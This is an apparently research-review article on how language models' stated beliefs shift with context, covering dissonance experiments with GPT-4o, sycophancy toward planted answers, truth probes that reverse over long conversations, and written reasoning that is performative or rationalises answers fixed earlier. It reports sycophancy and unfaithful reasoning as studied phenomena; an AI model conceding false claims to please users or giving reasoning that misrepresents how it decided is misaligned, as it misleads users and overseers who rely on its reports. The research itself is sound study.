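| Favourable | 0.846 (*d* = 2.01) | 1.241 (*d* = 2.75) |
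| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Hostile | −0.913 (*d* = 1.37) | −1.081 (*d* = 1.83) |

Apparent choice raised GPT-4o's ratings of Putin by *d* = 0.98 after favourable essays but lowered them by only *d* = 0.25 after hostile ones. The smaller effect was not significant when the researchers used only GPT-4o's numerical ratings and ignored its verbal descriptions, which sometimes did not match the numbers. The choice wording also slightly raised ratings after the control essay on statistics, so most of the asymmetry disappears when each essay is compared with the control from the same choice condition. Measured that way, choice increased the shift from 0.95 to 1.24 for favourable essays and from 0.81 to 1.09 for hostile ones, about a third in each case.

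The same figures mean that about three quarters of the shift occurred without any appearance of choice. People under orders barely change their views, so this larger part of the effect doesn't follow the human pattern. Lehr and colleagues accepted that it may have a different cause.

### From free choice to a "functional analog" of selfhood

Their argument rests on the remaining quarter. It runs as follows:

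1. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moves towards the essay it has just written.
2. It moves further when the prompt presents the essay as GPT-4o's own choice.
3. A model that merely continued the tone of its context would be indifferent to choice.
4. The essays written with apparent choice were no more persuasive than the others.
5. In people, choice matters because they relate the act to themselves, and every major theory of the effect assumes a self as the point of reference.
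6. GPT-4o therefore has something that plays the same role, a "functional analog" of the human sense of self.

Lehr and colleagues described the effect as mimicry that had emerged from training on human language, and said its mechanism was unknown. They did not claim that GPT-4o is conscious or has free will.

The first two steps are experimental results. For the fourth, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, favourability and how satisfying the argument was. The effect of choice hardly changed after adjusting for these ratings. This is a reasonable check, although Claude may have missed differences that affected GPT-4o.

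The third step is the weakest. It holds only if tone is all that carries over from the context, but the context also contains the reason the essay was written. Human authors usually agree with a side they chose to argue, but may not if they were told which side to take. A model that has learned this pattern should rate Putin higher after a favourable essay it freely chose to write than after one it was told to write, even without a sense of self. Besides differing in whether they offered a choice, only one prompt mentioned a shortage of favourable essays, and only the other contained "I insist".

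Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made a broader objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argued that everything a language model does in a conversation works through its context, so an experiment cannot rule out context as a rival explanation. Small changes in a prompt often have large and unintuitive effects, and they saw no evidence that the effect of choice was any different.

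Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first experiment three times. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message supplied a finished one. In both cases the ratings moved towards the essay, whether the experiment was run on the chat website, through the programming interface that developers use, or with the whole exchange pasted in as a single text. The model's opinion can therefore shift even when it hasn't written the essay. Its own essay might still have a larger effect, and Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their results don't undermine the second experiment. Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidated the critique's evidence and that they themselves had claimed only mimicry. The most useful test would combine the two designs. If apparent choice enlarged the shift just as much when somebody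 else had written the essay, there would be no reason to include a self in the explanation.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o treats text differently when a prompt calls it GPT-4o's own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured, described as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position over its original one in 91% of cases when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. On 20 of the dilemmas, removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was" cut the rate from 81% to 13%.

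GPT-4o responded to the label. Carried-over tone can't explain the difference, because the planted position was the same in each case, and neither can authorship, because GPT-4o had never given the answer. This fits the result of Kumaran and colleagues, where the bias they found disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model. But the label is also useful for prediction, since a model's previous answer is normally a good guide to its next one.

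The effect is much weaker in newer models. When the prompt called the planted position the model's own, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. All five newer models still adopted it 5 to 27 percentage points more often than when the prompt named another AI. GPT-4o's large shifts are therefore a poor guide to current systems. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), which also found that a model's identification with itself affects its answers, warns that models may behave differently on a chat website than through a programming interface. Lehr and colleagues collected all their GPT-4o data on the website.

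Wang and Koch also challenged the planted positions with a counterargument. When GPT-4o had adopted a planted position, it kept it 26% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 47% of the time. Each challenge was a fresh request that stated the planted position again, so it tested how well the label holds up against an argument. The model had no earlier commitment to defend, though Wang and Koch compared the result to the way people defend one.

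### Whether models recognise the experiment

The essay prompts closely follow wording that psychologists have used for decades, and a model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of such studies and their results. GPT-4o could have recognised the experiment and reproduced the known result, a kind of problem researchers call contamination.

Bose designed experiments to detect it. He ran each classic study with and without its name in the prompt, and with either the textbook materials or invented ones of the same structure. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed 83% of the time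 with the textbook lines and 39% with invented strings of symbols. In some of these responses it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The results were different for other effects. People tend to avoid a gamble when a choice is described as a gain and accept it when the same choice is described as a loss. Gpt-oss-120B showed almost none of this tendency until the prompt named it. The model never showed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

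Bose did not test induced compliance, the psychologists' term for the essay design, so the results bear on GPT-4o only by analogy. In gpt-oss-120B, conformity and the effect of describing gains or losses both disappeared when the prompt did not name the experiment. Lehr and colleagues never named theirs, which counts somewhat against the explanation that GPT-4o recognized the experiment. But the phrase "freely choose" is itself a clue, and Bose did not test whether such clues are enough for recognition. An essay about an invented politician, with a new pretext for the choice, would be a better test.

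Recognition also can't easily explain the largest part of the result. A model imitating the textbook finding would barely change its opinion after being ordered to write the essay, but GPT-4o changed its opinion a great deal. If recognition plays a part, it probably explains the extra third of the change that occurred when the model was given an apparent choice.

Giving a language model a famous experiment does not always reproduce the human result. Matyas and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 9B play participants in the peg-turning experiment, using the original survey questions and payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. Without added reasoning steps, Gemma rated the task at 1.15 after the small payment and 1.33 after the large one, whereas people had rated it higher after the small one. Simulated participants who had only agreed to describe the task, without praising it, rated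 it at 0.40. Praise seems to have carried over into the later rating, and the size of the payment made little difference. Gemma reproduced the human pattern only when the researchers added steps based on one of the psychological theories, such as looking for conflicts between attitudes and behaviour, and repeatedly adjusted the scenario.

Bose's experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, suggests that an essay should affect a model's later answers most when the model doesn't already know the answer. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of quantities it knew, but when the quantity was invented, its estimate was nearly the same as the number. A rating of Putin from 1 to 7 has no correct answer stored in the weights, so a recent essay can affect it more. When Wang and Koch argued against Qwen-3.7-Max's answers to factual questions, the model didn't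 move at all towards the positions they suggested, although it had moved on moral dilemmas. Writing an essay may therefore change a model's opinion of a politician but not its answer to a factual question, such as the melting point of a metal.

### Views and actions after discussion and reading

GPT-4o's ratings are asserted content. Nobody checked whether a favourable essay changed anything GPT-4o did. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured statements and actions separately. A stated belief, in their terms, is the model's response *y* to a question *x* about what it believes. A behaviour is the action *a* that it chooses from a set of software tools when given a task, where each choice implies a position. For example, a model might say that it supports veganism, or it might choose a vegan restaurant. A belief shift is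 a change in either one after the model has accumulated context *c*:

*p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) → *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) and *p*(*a* | *x*, ∅) → *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*)

Here ∅ means that the context is empty apart from the question or task.

The researchers asked each question before and after giving the model a task. In debates, two models from different companies argued over moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's views. The remaining tasks concerned politics. The model either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched such a subject on the web and wrote a report. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on relevant facts.

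| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
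| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The models' actions changed as well as their statements, which the essay studies cannot show. After debates, GPT-5 changed more of its statements than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. After web research, GPT-5 gave almost exactly the same political opinions as before, but about a tenth of its actions had changed, which asking only for its opinions would not have revealed.

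Under persuasion, most of the change in stated views came in the early rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing over the ten rounds. The persuasive technique affected the models' stated views but had no significant effect on their behaviour.

Geng and colleagues concluded that shifts in stated belief generally carry over into behaviour. Their percentages only weakly support this, because they don't show whether a model's actions changed on the same questions as its statements. Smolin and Wilder's method, which links a model's answers and decisions case by case, would give much better evidence that the same belief underlies both.

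### Text the model wrote and text it read

The models wrote only some of the context in these experiments. In the reading task, other people wrote all of the added material, and views still changed in every model. In the debates, the context included both the model's arguments and its opponent's. GPT-5 changed its mind more than half the time. Each pair disagreed at the start, so if both models defended their initial views, GPT-5 changed its mind after arguing repeatedly for its original position, which would suggest that the text it read influenced it more than the text it wrote. But GPT-5 may also have written concessions during the debate and then stayed consistent with them, in which case its own text contributed to the change.

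After doing research, a model still has its own notes and report in view. All six models changed fewer stated views after research than after reading, but they also had much less material in front of them, because the research agents quoted short excerpts and wrote brief summaries. The smaller change could be due to the amount of text rather than to who wrote it. With conservative works, stated views generally changed more as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Cummins and colleagues kept the content of the essays the same while changing who had written them, but none of the four tasks did this.

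Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the change. For each political question, they blanked out the sentences closest to it in meaning. After reading conservative works, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. They concluded that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But those 200 sentences alone also changed Grok 4's view in 90% of cases, so for this model either the sentences or the rest of the text was enough. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% without the sentences, but with 30 cases that is a drop from five to two.

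They took every measurement immediately after the task, with the text still in the context, and they did not examine the models' activations. A changed answer therefore may not mean that the model's belief changed, and the same is true of a truth-probe reading that reverses during a long conversation.

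## A long conversation that reverses which answers read as true

When a model changes its answers during a conversation, it might still represent the old answers as true, or its internal states might change too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models. They gave it conversations in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious or that it is a god, and after each turn they used a truth probe to see which answers Gemma represented as true. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers about the conversation's topic as truer than right ones, but its scores for general facts had changed little.

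### The factuality direction and the margin score

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, trained the probe on yes/no questions whose answers should not depend on the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. Otherwise, a probe could succeed just by telling "Yes" from "No".

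The researchers gave Gemma every question twice, once with "Yes" in the model's turn and once with "No", and recorded the activations while it processed that word, so they could see how Gemma represents an answer it would never give. They then fitted the probe on 90% of the questions, tested it on the rest, and called the resulting direction "factuality".

To follow the readings through a conversation, they computed a margin score. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and each question *qᵢ* has a correct answer *aᵢ⁺* and a wrong answer *aᵢ⁻*, then

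margin = Σᵢ [φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ⁺*) − φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ⁻*)]

The margin is positive when the probe scores the correct answers higher overall and negative when it scores the wrong ones higher. The table shows the calculation for two invented questions with invented scores.

| Question (correct answer) | Before: correct, wrong | Difference | After: correct, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening a chakra mend a broken bone? (No) | 3.0, −2.0 | 5.0 | −1.0, 2.0 | −3.0 |
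| Do bones mend whether or not anyone opens a chakra? (Yes) | 2.5, −1.5 | 4.0 | −2.0, −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Margin | | 9.0 | | −4.0 |

After the conversation, both answers to the second question read as false, but the wrong one less so. This counts as a reversal because the margin only compares the two answers. Under Slocum and colleagues' stricter test for implanted claims, only the first question would count as believed, because the probe misclassifies both of its answers.

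However, the subtraction cancels any drift that affects both answers equally, so a negative margin means that their order has changed. This is useful in the consciousness conversation, where the scores of all answers drifted towards "false". Such drifts can easily look like a failure of the probe. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes one in a 2026 study of probes that detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When users challenged an answer instead of suggesting a wrong one beforehand, a probe's accuracy fell to 51% at its original cut-off, but the probe still gave the sycophantic response the higher score in 79% of comparisons.

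### Opposite day

The first experiment used a very short conversation in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, with scripted replies from the model claiming that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, as the user had asked. The probe's margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba.

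The probe had probably learned to detect the expected answer, which was always the true one in its training examples. It is unlikely that three turns changed Gemma's belief about whether the Earth is larger than the Sun.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelled with the true answers, so the expected answer was no longer always the true one. They used this retrained probe in their main experiments on longer conversations. They chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out general questions, including questions asked during those conversations.

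The retraining protects the probe against one prompt, which reverses every answer at once, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe works in a conversation that changes the expected answers on a single topic. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a probe that failed when its task changed, even though it was trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts. It was trained on a game where the prompt stated the true value. On a version where the model had to work out the value, the probe ranked true above false as little as 28% of the time. New probes trained on that version made no errors from layer 24 onwards, so the truth was still readable.

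### Consciousness and chakras

The consciousness conversation came from Shanahan and Singler, who had earlier published a long exchange with another model about its inner life. The chakras conversation is a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers put both scripts into Gemma's context as if Gemma had produced them, and changed the model's name in borrowed conversations to "Gemma". They then tested general questions and questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). The table gives Gemma's accuracy.

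| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe readings followed the same pattern. Margins for general questions stayed roughly the same, while margins for questions on the topic became negative. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe could read factuality, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B model of the same family, and the 4B model showed little change.

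The general questions serve as a control. If a long context had simply broken the probe, it should have failed on questions about the speed of sound as well as those about chakras. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth direction without labelled answers, did fail in this way, often scoring below chance even on general questions after a conversation.

The correct answers to the consciousness questions are open to dispute, which weakens those results. The researchers added the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and it produced the clearer change in behaviour. Its effects also spread beyond chakras. After a conversation in which the model calls itself a god, Gemma wrongly answered more than a third of the questions about what it is.

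### Own words, scripts, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, to test whether it mattered that someone else had written the script. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin for consciousness questions reversed in much the same way. Reading a script that attributed the words to Gemma was therefore enough to affect its later states, even though Gemma had not generated them.

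This comparison uses one conversation, and the researchers compared the shapes of the two curves without testing for a difference in size. They could have missed a moderate effect of authorship. Both versions also placed the words in the model's own turn, so the result does not show whether the label matters or whether a model can recognise text it wrote.

The other conditions kept the writer the same and changed the model's role. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings for consciousness questions swung back and forth with the side the model was taking, even though the earlier arguments for both sides were still in its context. A settled belief would not change this way, though a momentary one might if the latest message always overrode the earlier ones.

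A further test added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the scripted reply criticises them. The margin for chakra questions recovered considerably but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The readings and the answers usually changed together in these experiments, so this exception suggests that a lower margin doesn't always mean the model will answer differently.

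Scripts in which the user asks for a story and the model's turn supplies one had much less effect. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations had. The stories were also in the model's own turn, so a false statement there is not enough to reverse the readings. The explicit pretence may protect the model's representation of the facts. But a story is also a single long reply, whereas in the conversations the model answers questions as itself over several exchanges, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

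### Steering before and after the conversation

The probe uses the model's activations from after the answer, so changing them could not change that answer. To test steering, the researchers fitted a different direction at the last token before the answer. This direction predicted whether the answer to a general question was "Yes" or "No".

A push along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", as intended, when there was no prior conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still had roughly its original effect. A developer who tested the intervention only on short prompts, or only on the consciousness conversation, would not have found that it could have the opposite effect.

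The steering result does not show that the factuality readings control Gemma's output, because the direction used for steering and the direction used for the readings come from different positions in the text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledged this. Yuqing Yang and Jia steered along the direction they had measured, so they have stronger evidence that the model uses it.

### Changed belief, role or meaning

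The reversal has at least three possible explanations. Gemma may have come to believe what the conversation says about chakras. It may be playing a character who believes it, which is the explanation Lampinen and colleagues favoured. Or the direction may no longer correspond to truth on that topic, in which case the probe's results are wrong and the model still represents the facts correctly.

Deleting the conversation cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Reading a conversation does not change the weights, so all three predict that Gemma's original answers and readings will return. They differ in what should happen while the conversation is still in the context.

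| Reading | With the conversation in view | With the conversation deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Gemma relies on the claim in unrelated tasks, and an instruction to drop the role does not help | The belief disappears with the text that supported it |
| Changed role | The readings change when the role does, and an instruction to drop it should restore the facts | Gemma returns to its usual role |
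| Changed meaning | A new probe trained during the conversation still ranks correct answers higher | The old probe works again |

The swings during the argument support the explanation that the model's role changed, as does *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked how far models moved from their usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. Qwen3 32B drifted furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy and stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing. Such drift would be likely in a discussion of machine consciousness. But a change of role may not fully explain the reversal, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that persona prompts barely move truth readings.

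Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, examined how the reversal develops from layer to layer. They told Llama 3.1 8B to be honest or to lie, and computed a separate factuality direction for each instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, where true and false statements first separated. They became perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite by the later layers. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint. The model seems to retrieve the fact first and then convert it into the answer the situation requires.

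Copying the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the directions, so the two probably have a common cause. These results fit well with the model having changed role, but they may not describe what happened in Gemma. There, the probe already ranked the correct answers about chakras lower in the first layers where it worked. The models and methods differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

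Other studies make a change of meaning plausible. As early as 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models* reported that truth directions are sensitive to context, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness changes the direction a probe learns. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on a model's first answers and left it unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5 7B the score rose when the model kept a wrong answer, and also when it switched to the right one. The probe was following the answer the model settled on, whether or not it was true. (On four of the other models, this did not hold up for new questions.)

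Patterns in training data may explain how a truth direction could come to depend on the surrounding text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a tiny model that developed a truth direction because true statements in its training data tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. For such a model, a conversation full of falsehoods is a sign that more will follow. This would explain the opposite day result, but it fits less well with the chakras conversation, where general facts kept their readings, and with the stories, which were full of false statements but changed the readings little.

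Added context does not usually reverse a model's truth direction, either. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compared truth directions with and without added context in four models and found that they converged in the middle layers. Probes also generally keep working as a conversation goes on. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that probes for states such as wellbeing and focus still separated high from low in turns 2 to 10. If the factuality direction changed its meaning in Gemma, it did so only for particular topics, which is hard to distinguish from a change in how the model represents those topics.

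A new probe could help if it were trained on both general questions and questions about chakras, all asked during the conversation. If it were trained only on chakra questions, the correct answer would always be the one Gemma no longer gives, so the probe could succeed by detecting unexpected answers. Lampinen and colleagues did not report training such a probe, or testing whether Gemma used its claims about chakras in an unrelated task. Without the second test, there is little reason to call the reversal an operative belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* raises a more basic objection to calling this kind of drift a change of mind. New input may simply put the model in a new state, and there may have been no earlier belief to change.

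### What happens when the text is gone

Telling a model to ignore a conversation is different from deleting it, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) proposes testing the two separately. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, made a comparison of this kind, measuring only behaviour. They chose factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, had a user push a false answer until the model accepted it, and then asked the question again with different parts of the conversation kept in the context. Each version told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims.

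With the whole conversation in its context, the small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. It got 42 right when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement remained, so it still knew most of the answers, even though telling it to disregard the claims in the conversation had not been enough to recover them. Oddly, it got only 23 right when the researchers deleted the messages pressuring it but kept its own correct first answer, perhaps because it mistook that answer for one of the claims it was supposed to disregard.

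Most other models needed no such help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B answered all 62 of its questions correctly when the researchers asked again, with the false answer still in its context. Six larger models, including gpt-oss-120B, together got 79 of 87 right with the conversation history and 75 without it. These models seem to have conceded the false answer without relying on it afterwards. Even a failure to recover is weak evidence of belief. Of 126 answers that five models gave with the full history in context, 68 were correct, 20 endorsed the false claim, and 36 hedged or declined to answer.

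These false answers came from a user, and Dutta and colleagues did not examine activations, so the results bear on the chakras conversation only indirectly. They show that an error from the context can disappear when that context is removed. Errors that a model makes on its own are more persistent. Tran took 81 such errors that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again, and asked it the same questions in a new chat. It got all 81 wrong again.

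## Written reasoning and the moment the answer is settled

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over thousands of words. This text goes into the context, so it may lead the model to its conclusion. It may instead describe a conclusion the model reached before it wrote anything. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models can give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out the feature of the prompt that produced it. Researchers have since found ways to track a model's answer sentence by sentence as it reasons.

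### Three ways to predict the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly asks for recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At successive points in the reasoning, they used three methods to predict the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong:

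- An attention probe reads the model's activations. An ordinary linear probe, which looks at one token at a time, predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers only 32% of the time. The attention probe learns which tokens to draw on and combines them, and it reached 88%. After training on random labels it scored 28%, about the same as guessing, so it was not working out the answers by itself.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short. The researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, begin the answer for the model, and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
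- A monitor sees only the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and predicted the model's choice, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign of one. Its instructions told it not to solve the question.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

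### The performativity score

To measure this over many questions, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the reasoning and compared how steeply the curves rose:

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

They smoothed the curves, took the difference in each twentieth of the reasoning, and averaged. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the score is 0.45. If both rise from 40% to 90%, the score is 0. (These accuracies are invented.)

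| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 can usually recall the answer from its weights. The probe is accurate from the start and has little room to improve, while the monitor becomes accurate only later, as the text reveals the answer. On GPQA, the model has to work the answer out. All the methods start with low accuracy and improve together, so the score is close to zero. The probe was trained on MMLU and is less accurate on GPQA, so it might miss an answer the model settled on early, but forced answering doesn't use the probe and gives nearly the same score. The contrast between the benchmarks is much weaker in GPT-OSS, whose GPQA score is about half its MMLU score.

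A probe can score highly even when the model could still change its answer, if the model usually ends up with the answer it first leaned towards. For example, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched answers. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

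### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

Larger models seem to settle recall questions sooner. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The 7B, 14B and 32B models were similar and fell between the smallest model and DeepSeek-R1. A smaller model can recall fewer of the answers, so it needs more written reasoning for the same question.

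Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking is part of the performance. They separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Changes of course, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", appeared 0.020 times per step in these responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. The researchers conclude that backtracking reflects real uncertainty, and describe it as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe. A roughly twofold difference is too small to support "almost exclusively". They also found that changes of course in the text did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence, so a "Wait" is poor evidence that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

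If the answer is settled early, the rest of the reasoning is wasted computation. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. In both cases, the model kept 97% of its original performance.

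### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A probe may detect an answer only because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name the model was about to write 97% of the time. Another, trained to find the eventual answer, was right 22% of the time, where guessing would give 19%. In a separate test on MMLU, with Qwen3-8B and a probe that could use the whole text so far, the final answer was much easier to detect than the next option mentioned. The MMLU test is closer to the one on DeepSeek-R1 and supports its finding, but it differs from the puzzle test in too many ways to say what reversed the result.

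Probing before the reasoning starts largely avoids the problem. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models this way on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores were at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

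Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning to match. In one case, steering towards "yes" led a model to state that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The researchers steered at every token of the reasoning, so this is better evidence that the direction controls the answer than that the answer was fixed beforehand. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to call a software tool. Using probes, they could read some of these decisions before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalised the change in their reasoning.

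A model that settles on an answer early can still change it to match the written reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need any reasoning to spot anachronisms, but every model changed more than half of its answers on that task when the researchers inserted flawed reasoning for the opposite answer.

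### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and forced an answer. If *pᵢ* is the model's confidence in the forced answer after sentence *i*, that sentence's contribution is *pᵢ* − *pᵢ₋₁*. They call the sentence with the largest contribution the commitment boundary. They kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning, which removed most simple recall questions.

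The boundary was usually sharp. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problem. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes held a different answer with confidence and then dropped it. After it, they kept hedging and rechecking, but this had little effect on the answer.

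The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The text after the boundary therefore still affects the answer, since changing half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

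Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, found that steps that affect the answer are mixed with steps that don't throughout the reasoning, and that later steps have more influence on average. They scored each step by how much altering its numbers changed the probability of the final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and averaged the two. About 35% of the steps that the large open model Kimi K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems changed the probability by half a percentage point or less. The measurement with altered earlier steps is probably why these results disagree with those of Scalena and colleagues about late steps. A late step that restates a result adds nothing when the earlier steps are intact, but it can preserve the answer when they are altered.

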